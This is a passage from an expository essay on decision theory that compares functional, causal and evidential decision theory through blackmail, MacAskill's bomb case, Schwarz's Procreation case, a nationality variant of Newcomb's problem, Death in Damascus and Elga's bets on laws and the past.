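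She would still refuse if the blackmailer sometimes made mistakes. Suppose that 0.09% of the time the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs an average of $900, while paying costs $1,000. Above an error rate of 0.1%, Fiona pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay, which must be a slip for 0.11%.)

Schwarz calls this kind of advice insane. In his version, the victim can escape ruin by paying $1 once. He knows that nothing similar will happen to him again, so refusing can't deter anyone. According to FDT, he should still refuse if the blackmailer is reliable enough, because someone who refuses would probably not have received the threat. Schwarz answers, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

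Counting winnings doesn't settle it either, because the result depends on who is counted. Those who pay do better among people already being blackmailed, but those who would refuse do better among everyone a blackmailer might consider, because they get fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think such averages are the right test. He would compare how well each theory does across a wide range of problems, no matter how people came to face them.

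In a reply to Schwarz, a LessWrong user called dxu questions whether the victim is really facing a threat. The victim might exist only in the blackmailer's imagination as he decides whether to make the threat. If the victim refuses, he is probably hypothetical and doesn't face ruin. When a commenter pointed him to this reply, Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version of himself. That is a reasonable answer from someone who has received a blackmailer's letter, but a perfect imitation of him would give the same answer.

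### The bomb in the left box

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which the agent's life is at stake. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her to predict which she would take. It put a bomb in Left if it predicted Right, and nothing there if it predicted Left. Its predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, the predictor explained that it predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

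Carl and Eve take Right. FDT recommends Left. If her procedure returns "Right", she almost certainly has to pay $100. If it returns "Left", there is a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake. Let D be the cost to her of burning to death, in dollars. Leaving out a negligible term, Left is better if

D ÷ 10²⁴ < $100

so D would have to be more than $10²⁶ for her to take Right. If she values her life at $1,000,000, the expected cost of Left is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. But the bomb is in front of her.

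MacAskill argues that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest payoff. He considers this one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory. One might object that nobody should be completely certain what a box contains. MacAskill replies that people can be certain of their evidence, and that a similar principle would cover cases where they are nearly certain.

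Fiona already violated Guaranteed Payoffs when she left $1,000 beside a full transparent box. So does anyone who pays Parfit's driver, as several commenters pointed out. Vaniver described a milder example, in which a predictor offers to bet its $2 against her $1 on a fair coin. When she wins, it pays only if it predicts that she would have paid after losing. If she loses, the principle implies that she should keep her dollar, since paying brings her nothing. But a predictor who foresees this won't pay her when she wins, so a bet worth 50 cents on average becomes worthless to her.

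These examples show that the principle has unwelcome implications, but MacAskill could accept them. As with the prisoner's dilemma, he could say that keeping the dollar is the right act even though the right sort of person hands it over.

### A bet she could still call off

Demski defends taking Left using the probabilities the agent had before she looked in the box. MacAskill specifies that the predictor almost never fails, so agents who would take Left almost never find a bomb. Demski says that complaining about the rare agent who does is like complaining about a bet at a trillion trillion to one in your favour because you happened to lose. Vaniver compares MacAskill's objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

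The comparison isn't quite fair to MacAskill, because the agent with the bomb in front of her can still take Right, while a gambler who has lost can't withdraw the bet and a passenger can't get off in mid-air. If they could, they should, however sensible it was to bet or to board. A defender of FDT has to add that the good odds were available only to someone who wouldn't withdraw, as in Vaniver's coin toss. That is true, and it explains why the agent would want to bind herself to Left in advance. MacAskill and Demski disagree about whether she should still take Left when nothing binds her.

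Demski also proposes that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite process for putting agents into it, and should judge the agents by how well they do under that whole process. MacAskill's description includes such a process because it specifies the predictor and its error rate. If he had described only a choice between burning and paying $100, with no predictor, FDT would recommend paying. Demski adds that his defence doesn't require supposing anything impossible. Ordinary game theory can represent the problem as a one-player game, and taking Left is part of the best strategy for the whole game, though not for the part that begins once the agent has seen the bomb.

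One commenter thought that the bomb itself distorts people's judgement, because most people would refuse $100 to press a button with a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. They suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, agents who would take Left lose $10 on average and agents who would take Right lose $99. An agent who sees the fine and takes Left anyway loses $900 more than she had to. Many people still see this as a mistake, but not as madness, since it is close to paying Parfit's driver.

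### Perhaps she is the simulation

Another defence of Left uses the fact that the predictor ran a simulation. MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If she saw no bomb, she would have taken Left, so a real agent who does see a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. The predictor never considered the real agent's response to a bomb, so that response isn't connected to what is in the box. In that case she should take Right, which is also what FDT recommends.

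Suppose instead that the simulated agent saw a bomb too. Then an agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is the simulation, taking Left harms nobody and saves the real agent $100. This gives even a causal decision theorist some reason to take Left, if she cares what happens to her real self.

The strength of the reason depends on what she expects to do. If she expects to take Left, a real agent like her almost never sees a bomb, so she is almost certainly the simulation and Left is safe. If she expects to take Right, the simulated agent and the real one both see a bomb. Counting them equally, she has a 50% chance of being real, so taking Left would carry a 50% chance of killing her. Whichever choice she expects to make therefore looks like the better one. The possibility of being simulated makes Left less absurd, but it doesn't show that she should take it.

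One commenter thought that the argument fails for someone with a common kind of selfishness. Such a person cares about herself and not about another person who happens to be her copy. If she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her, because she will cease to exist as soon as she makes it. If she is real, Left will kill her. So she takes Right. The commenter pointed out that theories like FDT can't represent her values. They rank whole histories of the world, and a history doesn't mark which person in it is "me", so they treat her as caring about her copies even if she doesn't.

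Someone replied that even this selfish person would have wanted to bind herself to Left before she opened her eyes. The commenter agreed, but said that since she hadn't done so, she could reasonably take Right, and saw no answer to this unless such selfishness is a mistake. This seems to be the best argument for Right. It rejects the values FDT assigns her but doesn't dispute the claim about what depends on what. The argument also wouldn't help someone who wanted to one-box in the nationality case, because a predictor who reads passports doesn't simulate anybody.

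A predictor might also be accurate without simulating anyone, and then the agent can be sure that she is real. *Reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* has a version of the case with no note and no simulation, in which the predictor considered exactly what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. The agent can either burn or choose a glitter bomb, which means a few hours of cleaning. In the post's example, a follower of commitment theory weeps, reaches for the glitter, finds that he can't betray his past self, and burns. The author hopes this makes the choice easier to understand but admits that it is still counterintuitive.

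Academic philosophers have also proposed theories similar to the idea of acting on commitments one would have made. Schwarz groups FDT with Justin Fisher's disposition-based theory and Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory. Meacham's theory, which recommends doing what you would have bound yourself to do, is the closest to FDT according to the July 2026 post.

### A father who reasoned the same way

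In a case that Schwarz calls Procreation, no earlier self could have made the commitment. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father might well have had none, and then the man would never have been born. So FDT recommends that he have children.

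Let V be the value to him of existing without children, c the cost to him of having them, and r the probability that his father used his procedure. If his father decided in some other way, the fact that his father had a child doesn't depend on his own output, so he holds it fixed. Then

EU(have children) = V − c

EU(don't) = (1 − r) × V

and FDT recommends having children if r × V is greater than c. If existing is worth $1,000,000 to him and children would cost him $300,000, he should have them if r is above 30%. Carl holds his own existence fixed and has no children.

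Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have a much worse life than CDT agents here. A defender can answer that the comparison is uneven, because Schwarz's CDT agent benefits from a father who decided differently from him. If every man used the same procedure as his father, most families of CDT agents facing this choice would have died out. But this answer requires counting people who were never born as having done badly. Among people who exist, those without children are better off by c. Schwarz says he can't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT does better here.

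A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the case is incoherent. If each man had children because his own father had reasoned the same way, the chain must start somewhere. The founder had no such father, so he had no reason to make himself miserable by having children. He would have had none, and no descendants would exist to face the problem. Schwarz replied that the case is possible because he never meant the father's decision to match the son's with certainty. The founder also might not have known he was the founder, in which case he had the same evidence as his descendants and would have reached the same conclusion.

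Vladimir Nesov makes the general point in a comment on Carlsmith (2021), *Can you control the past?*: an agent's policy determines how its instances act, but it can also determine which instances exist. Nesov takes this as a reason to think of the agent as the algorithm rather than as any one instance. On that view, the man in Schwarz's case is asking what the algorithm should do, which is not what most people are asking when they wonder whether to have children. The algorithm does better by having more instances if even a miserable one is worth having.

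Procreation is harder for FDT than Bomb in one respect. Parfit's hitchhiker and the agent with the bomb would both have gained by binding themselves earlier, which persuades some people to accept FDT's answer even if they have no interest in mathematical functions. The man in Schwarz's case could never have gained this way, because he had already been born by the time he could promise anything. The only support for FDT's answer in his case is the logical connection between his output and his father's. The same was true for the agent whose twin grew up independently on the far side of the universe, but she didn't yet know what her twin had done.

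### Parents who emigrated

Schwarz's case extends easily to nationality, which he doesn't discuss. Suppose an agent's parents were living in Leeds when her mother was pregnant with her. They were offered work in Glasgow, thought it over and moved, and their daughter was born a Scot. (If they had moved before she was conceived, staying in Leeds might have meant having a different child, and her existence would be at stake again.) Thirty years later, she is offered work in Lisbon, but moving would leave her $5,000 worse off. She knows she will soon meet a predictor who fills the opaque box for anyone born in Scotland.

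Let r be the probability that her parents used her procedure and that their situation was the same as hers in every way that matters to the procedure. If her procedure returned "stay", then with probability r her parents stayed in Leeds, she is English and the box is empty. Her nationality therefore depends on her procedure's output after all. Moving to Lisbon gains her r × $1,000,000, and FDT recommends it if r is above 0.5%. Carl stays in Glasgow and takes both boxes.

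In a realistic family, r would probably be much lower than the resemblance between parents and children suggests. Her parents moved because the job was good. She would move because of a predictor and what her parents did, and they had neither reason. A procedure that returns "move" for her reasons might have returned "stay" for theirs. Schwarz avoids this difficulty by stipulating that father and son faced exactly the same choice. The nationality case would need a similar stipulation, perhaps that her parents also believed they owed their birthplace to a move and expected to meet a predictor who would reward moving.

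Even with that stipulation, her nationality depends only on the choice about moving to Lisbon. When she later faces the two boxes, she sets the node for her procedure's output in that problem. Her parents weren't deciding about boxes when they left Leeds, so no path leads from that node to her birthplace, and she should take both boxes. A fact can be downstream of one of a procedure's outputs but not another, so the downstream test has to specify the choice as well as the procedure.

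The commenter who answered MacAskill wrote that an abstract decision procedure doesn't control whether someone is Scottish. This is true of the choice between boxes for anyone with an ordinary family history. It isn't true of every choice and every possible family, because it depends on how the person came to be Scottish. The commenter's conclusion about MacAskill's case still holds, since MacAskill doesn't mention emigrating parents.

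Some readers will think the daughter's move to Lisbon is enough to refute FDT, because she gives up $5,000 for the sake of having been born in Glasgow, where she knows she was born. People who think it absurd to leave $1,000 beside a full transparent box will find her move absurd for the same reason. Someone who would leave the $1,000 has accepted most of the reasoning behind the move, with a predictor in the place of the parents. But she could leave the money because she would have promised to if given the chance, and still consistently reject the move to Lisbon, since the daughter could not have promised her parents anything before she was born.

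FDT's supporters might try to do the same by choosing a starting point. Vaniver says that an FDT agent should do well from a problem's natural starting point, not from just any point. If that point is the moment when she could first reason, she already existed and was already Scottish, so she would hold both facts fixed and stay in Glasgow. She would still pay Parfit's driver, because she reached the desert later, and she would still cooperate with her distant twin, whose choice she hasn't yet learned. This version gives more attractive advice, but it needs a reason for starting there. A man who first hears of Parfit's driver when he is already at the cash machine could say, with some justification, that his problem starts there.

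## What it means to control something in a deterministic world

The daughter who moves to Lisbon in order to have been born in Glasgow seems to think that she can control the past. Functional decision theorists make a similar claim about Newcomb's prediction, and the commenter who answered MacAskill rejected such a claim about nationality. "Control" can mean at least three relations, and these claims are true for some and false for others.

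An agent can control a fact by causing it, as she controls a lamp by flipping its switch. CDT counts only this kind of control. She can also control a fact in the sense that it would have been different if she had chosen differently. People usually control what they cause in this second sense too, but not always. If two people each throw a lit match into a haystack, each match helps to cause the fire, yet the hay would still have burned if only one of them had thrown a match. FDT's supporters think an agent can also control a fact in the second sense without causing it. In their view, a distant twin's choice would have been different if the agent's procedure had returned something else, though nothing she does causes that choice.

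The weakest relation between a choice and a fact, and the only one evidential decision theory (EDT) requires, is evidence: someone who learns of an agent's choice should think the fact more likely. Few people would call this control, since carrying an umbrella gives the neighbours evidence of rain but has no influence on the weather.

| Sense of "control" | Theory that relies on it | Newcomb's prediction | Nationality in an ordinary family |
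|---|---|---|---|
| Her act causes the fact | CDT | No | No |
| The fact would differ if her procedure's output did | FDT | Yes | No |
| Her act is evidence for the fact | EDT | Yes | Yes, until she knows her nationality |

### One act and one output

Yudkowsky and Soares expect critics to call FDT agents deluded because Fiona, the FDT agent, acts as though she could control mathematical functions and events in her own past. They reply that Carl, the CDT agent, is in the same position. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, so Carl can perform only one of the acts he considers, yet he decides by imagining himself performing each of them. Fiona likewise imagines her function returning each possible output, though it can return only one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any principled objection to her controlling the output would also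 show that Carl doesn't control his act, so worries about control give no reason to prefer either theory.

*Decision and foreknowledge*, a paper on causal decision theory (CDT), assumes that facts about the future are as fixed as facts about the past. On that assumption, if being fixed were enough to rule out control, nobody would control what she has for breakfast tomorrow. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody can control what is already fixed.

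This argument is a weaker answer to the complaint about impossibility. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Carl as imagining that his act changes while the behaviour of his decision function stays the same, which would be as impossible as anything Fiona imagines. Schwarz replies that when Carl considers taking one box, he can imagine that his decision function returns "one-box" and that he acts on it. Schwarz thinks that the versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms never require impossible suppositions about ordinary acts, and that Pearl's probably doesn't either. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same reply, arguing that CDT holds fixed which things depend causally on the act, but not the initial conditions of the universe, so Carl never has to imagine that those conditions determine one act while he performs another.

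Schwarz and Bentham's Bulldog are right that Carl's and Fiona's suppositions differ. Carl takes one box in some possible world with a slightly different history, but Fiona's supposition is a counterpossible (it supposes something impossible) if she keeps the same function. An objection to counterpossibles therefore applies only to Fiona's supposition, so Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "any principled objection" is too strong.

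But the reply leaves Carl with a problem of his own, because his act causes neither the initial conditions of the universe nor its laws. If he holds fixed everything his act doesn't cause, he holds both fixed, and together they rule out the act he is trying to imagine. If he lets the initial conditions vary, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, his scenario is possible, but he has a different past in it, which is very close to what critics find absurd in Fiona.

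### An appointment in Aleppo

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that even if Carl's scenarios are possible, they mislead him about what he will get. Their main example is Death in Damascus, which the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because Death's appointment book had listed Aleppo all along.

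In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly where people will be. Surviving is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Fiona reasons that Death will be wherever she goes, so she stays home and saves the $1,000.

Let p be Carl's probability that he will stay. Since he knows how good Death's predictions are, p is also his probability that the book says "Damascus". But when he compares his options, he treats the book as the same whichever city he chooses:

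EU(stay) = (1 − p) × $1,000,000

EU(flee) = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

If Carl is 90% sure that he will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing is worth $899,000, so he gets ready to flee. He then expects to be in Aleppo, so p, his probability of staying, falls and staying looks better. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which uses smaller sums, follows Joyce's account, in which Carl keeps revising his probabilities until neither option looks better. This happens when p is 50.05% and both options are worth $499,500. On Joyce's view he may then do either, although if he flees, he pays $1,000 and still dies, in Aleppo.

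The real problem is that Carl values his options at $499,500, as if he had about an even chance of living, even though he is certain that he will die. Yudkowsky and Soares show how this can hurt him by offering him a truly random coin for $1. If he lets the coin choose his city, even Death can't predict where he will be, and he has a 50% chance of survival. Carl calculates that the coin is worth $500,000 minus an average travel cost of $500. That is the same $499,500 he thinks he already has, so he won't pay the dollar.

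Schwarz says that most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT goes wrong in cases like this. They can point out that once Death has written in his book, one of the two cities is safe, and the man would live if he went there. This is true on their reading of "would", but it doesn't help Carl, because he never ends up in the safe city. He chooses by a number that doesn't describe what happens to anyone in his position. This objection to CDT seems stronger than the charge of impossibility, though it doesn't settle Newcomb's problem, where Carl's ranking of his options never changes.

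Holding nationality fixed doesn't mislead anyone in this way. A Scot who holds it fixed expects $1,001,000 from two-boxing. In the earlier illustration, one Scot in ten two-boxes, and each of them gets that amount.

### Betting on the laws and on the past

Carl's difficulty with determinism can also cost him money. Suppose the world is deterministic and someone did not blink a moment ago. If she had blinked, either the past or the laws of nature would have been different. Lewis held that the laws would have been different, because a tiny "miracle" shortly before the blink would have broken one of our laws. He denied that this gives anyone the power to break laws. She was able to blink, and a law would have been broken if she had, but her blink would not have caused the breach. The philosopher Cian Dorr held that the past would have been different instead.

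Arif Ahmed designed bets that force causal decision theorists to take a side, and the philosopher Adam Elga turned them into a proof. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out the proof and tries to answer it. Let D be a deterministic theory of the laws of nature, and suppose the agent is 99% sure that D is true. Let H be the statement that the universe began in one of the states from which, according to D, she will now raise her hand. She faces two separate problems, and in each she either raises her hand or keeps it down. With illustrative stakes, they pay as follows:

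| | Laws bet: D true | Laws bet: D false | Past bet: H true | Past bet: H false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise her hand | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Keep it down | $0 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the laws bet, she should surely raise her hand, since she is nearly certain of D. The past bet has the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. In that bet, a causal decision theorist wants to keep her hand down, because she can't cause the universe to have begun differently, and keeping her hand down gets her an extra $1,000 however it began.

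If D is true, H is true exactly when she raises her hand. Suppose she holds the laws fixed, so she stays 99% sure of D whichever act she imagines. When she imagines raising her hand, H is at least 99% likely, so raising it in the past bet is worth at least $990,000. When she imagines keeping it down, H is at most 1% likely, so keeping it down is worth at most $11,000. She gets the verdict she wanted in the laws bet, but she has to raise her hand in the past bet, which amounts to one-boxing.

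Suppose instead that she holds the past fixed, so that H has the same probability, h, whichever act she imagines. If she raises her hand, D can be true only where H is true. If she keeps it down, D must be false wherever H is true. So

Supposing she raises it: P(D) ≤ h

Supposing she keeps it down: P(not D) ≥ h

In the laws bet, raising her hand is then worth at most h × $1,000, and keeping it down is worth at least that much. She can keep her hand down in the past bet, as she wanted, but she never has a reason to bet on laws she is 99% sure of.

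Elga proves that no single way of supposing acts will have her raise her hand in the laws bet and also keep it down in the past bet, however small the sure payment, as long as she gives zero probability to combinations that D rules out. Schwarz mentions one way out, which is to follow Dorr and deny that the state of the world thousands of years ago is outside her present control. On that view, a version of CDT based on what would have happened gives the answers Ahmed prefers. But a causal decision theorist who takes this way out can no longer object to Fiona that the past never depends on a present choice.

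### Probabilities that move during deliberation

Carl's probabilities shifted as he made up his mind, which caused him trouble in Damascus, but Fusco uses this same feature to defend CDT. In one example, a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected him to take the bus there. If he is 75% sure that he will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. But if he boards the bus anyway, he grows more confident that the money is in Secaucus. Once he is more than 40% sure that he will go, going looks better, and he arrives certain that he did better than he would have by staying. Fusco's version of CDT permits either choice. Under an older version from Brian Skyrms, an agent who starts 75% sure of staying will stay.

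According to Fusco, the bets on the laws and the past work in a similar way. An agent can start both problems with the same beliefs. In the laws bet, she becomes confident that she will raise her hand, and so that H is true. In the past bet, she becomes confident that she will keep it down, and so that H is false. Elga's proof assumes the same probabilities in both problems, but hers differ by the time she acts. If she has to settle both bets with the same movement of her hand, she faces a third problem with the payoffs added together. If the stake on the laws is more than $1,000, this third problem isn't a Newcomb problem, so CDT doesn't require her to keep her hand down.

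This answers the proof as Elga stated it, but she still has to let the past vary in one bet and the laws vary in the other. The inequalities for a fixed past hold for every value of h, so a change in h can't give her a reason to raise her hand in the laws bet. To prefer raising it, she has to think that D would still have been true if she had kept it down, which means that the past would have been different. To prefer keeping it down in the past bet, she has to think that H would still have been false if she had raised it, which means that D would have been false.

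Fusco replies to Dorr that an agent can decide where to go in New Jersey without settling whether the past or the laws would have been different. That seems right, because her payoff there doesn't depend on which laws are true, whereas in Elga's problems it does.

Fusco also reports a different defence, by Joyce (2016). Joyce argues that if D is true, one of the agent's two options is impossible, though she can't tell which, so she isn't facing a decision. Joyce therefore lets her ignore the possibility that D is true, even if she is confident that it is. She then keeps her hand down in the past bet. Taken literally, though, this defence also has her keep it down in the laws bet, and so bet against a theory she is 99% sure of. Joyce in effect accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's point that a deterministic agent has only one possible act, and infers that she has nothing to decide.

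### A message on a distant whiteboard

Carlsmith argues in *Can you control the past?* that people control some things they don't cause. His main example is a twin prisoner's dilemma between identical deterministic programs with identical inputs. Each program has a whiteboard in its room, and whatever one writes on its board, the other writes too. An agent in this position can put a message on the other board, even if it is light-years away, by writing the message on her own.

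Carlsmith makes the same complaint about CDT here as Yudkowsky and Soares make in the Death in Damascus problem. A CDT agent who is 99% sure that her copy will defect values cooperating at $10,000, even though the copy would also cooperate if she did, and she would get $1,000,000.

Carlsmith distinguishes controlling something from changing it. Suppose someone copied the agent on Monday and both copies choose on Friday. What Monday's program would do on Friday was already a fact on Monday, and she can't change that fact the way she can swap the milk in her fridge for juice. But if the world is deterministic, she can't change the future that way either. When she chooses on Friday, she settles what had been true all along. Carlsmith concludes that she can influence the past about as much as she can influence the future.

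This is a better form of the parity argument, because it doesn't involve a function returning an impossible answer. But she still can't use it to work out which parts of the past her choice settles. Carlsmith has a test for that, based on an idea of Drescher's. In it, you play Newcomb's problem over and over with toy money, choosing however you like, on a whim or after elaborate reasoning. If the box is full every time you one-box and empty every time you two-box, you will soon feel that you can decide what it contains.

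A Scot who tries this with the predictor who reads passports will find the box full every time, whatever she chooses, because her choices can't change her passport. After 100 rounds of one-boxing she has $100,000,000 in toy money, and after 100 rounds of two-boxing she has $100,100,000. Carlsmith notices a similar problem with the smoking lesion. If someone could live many toy lives and refrain from smoking in all of them, either she would never have the lesion, and so would seem to control how common it is, or the correlation between smoking and the lesion would break down. He suspects the latter.

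He adds that many of the correlations in Newcomb's problem would also break down if people experimented with their choices, and that an agent should still one-box if the correlation holds when the money is real. This exception doesn't give a Scot control over her nationality, even if Scots tend to one-box only for real money, because she can repeat the test with real money and will still be Scottish afterwards.

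### Whether the person or the algorithm is in control

Soares tells Carlsmith in *notes on can you control the past* that much of the strangeness comes from the word "you". He thinks that if two identical copies of someone exist, there is no further fact about which one is her, so it is unsurprising that both copies' arms move when she moves her arm. People rarely have such copies, but they often share with others a much smaller part of themselves, the part that makes decisions in simple problems.

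Soares illustrates this with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but one who hunts it alone catches nothing and would have done better to hunt a hare. If he and Carlsmith played, both would do the same short calculation and reach the same answer. Soares thinks that calculation would determine what both of them did, and neither would control the other. But if they had to draw identical pictures that would make a child laugh, they would fail, because each drawing would depend too much on the particular person drawing it.

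Soares thinks his algorithm controls what happens after each point where something runs it, and some of those points are in his past. He doesn't think he personally controls the past. Carlsmith asks whether Soares controls the algorithm's output. Soares answers that the algorithm's output controls him, though he grants that much more of a person is involved in the choice when she is still wavering between decision theories.

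Levinstein and Soares give a different account in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They say an agent controls her algorithm because she is free to cooperate or defect, and that she therefore controls her twin's algorithm too. But her freedom shows only that her own act is up to her. Showing that she also controls her twin's algorithm requires an arrow from the function to both of them, and a critic of FDT doubts that arrow. The version in the notes is closer to FDT's formula.

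Soares also says that nothing can control what happened before its earliest instance. A Scot, considered as a person, therefore can't control her birthplace, because she was born before she could reason. But her algorithm might still control it, because somebody in ancient Athens may have run the same one long before she was born. To rule this out, she also needs to know that no effect of those earlier decisions determined where she was born. That is a safe assumption in an ordinary family, but Schwarz designed the case of the father who reasoned the same way to make it false.

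### Whether the "if" has to be causal

Carl might say that Fiona's arrows don't count because they aren't causal. Several philosophers have questioned whether a causal decision theorist is entitled to that objection.

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Wolfgang Spohn (2012) argued that causal decision theorists should one-box. He added the agent's decision situation, meaning her beliefs, desires and intentions, to the model as a cause of her act. If the predictor bases the prediction on that situation, an ordinary causal arrow also leads from it to the prediction. Spohn's argument uses no arrows from mathematical functions, so it gives no reason to cooperate with a twin who independently came to reason the same way. In the nationality case it favours two-boxing, because the agent's beliefs and intentions about the boxes didn't cause her to be Scottish.

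Brian Hedden argued in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) that an agent should consider what would happen if she performed each act, whether or not the act would cause it. The haystack case shows that what would happen if she acted can differ from what her act would cause. The two also differ under determinism, since either the past or the laws would have been different if she had acted differently, although she can't cause a difference in either. Dmitri Gallow replied in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024) that most of CDT's founders had already defined it by such conditionals, so Hedden was defending a standard version of the theory under a new name.

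Schwarz likewise describes CDT as evaluating an option by what would be the case if it were chosen, and credits John Collins with the point that "causal" is a poor label if the conditionals needn't track causes. On this understanding, Carl has to object that Fiona's conditionals are false. Schwarz makes that objection by appealing to ordinary English. If the opaque box is empty, we would naturally say that someone who took only that box would get an empty box. Most people do talk this way, but that doesn't show that she should use such conditionals to choose. In Damascus, Carl used conditionals of this kind and refused to pay a dollar for an even chance of survival.

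### Why a birthplace stays the same

If Dorr is right, the past would have been different all the way back to the beginning of the universe had a Scot chosen differently. That includes the day she was born, so she may seem to control her nationality after all.

Dorr's own view, in *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (2016), rules this out. He argues that if she had acted differently, history would typically have been only very slightly different until shortly before the act. Some particles would have been in slightly different places on the day of her birth, but her mother would still have been in Glasgow. The statement H in the past bet is so exact that a difference this small can make it false, whereas "She was born in Scotland" is true across an enormous range of slightly different histories. On Lewis's view she is even further from controlling where she was born, because the miracle he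 posits happens only just before the choice, decades after her birth.

The same reasoning casts doubt on control over Newcomb's prediction. A difference too small for the predictor to notice might change the agent's choice, and the box would then have had the same contents. Dorr's view therefore supports one-boxing only if the predictor would detect whatever had been different, as a perfect predictor would if it worked from the exact state of the world. Fiona needs her logical arrow for predictors who work from a rougher model.

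A stronger correlation between nationality and choice wouldn't help the Scot either, even if every Scot so far had one-boxed. In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares imagines someone choosing between a cookie and a bonk on the head, where her choice is supposed to match a coin already tossed. He finds it odd to think she controls the coin, because nothing links it to her or her algorithm. If she chose the other way, the coin would stay as it landed, and the claim that her choice matches it would be false. Likewise, if a Scot took both boxes, she would still be Scottish, and the rule about Scots would have an exception.
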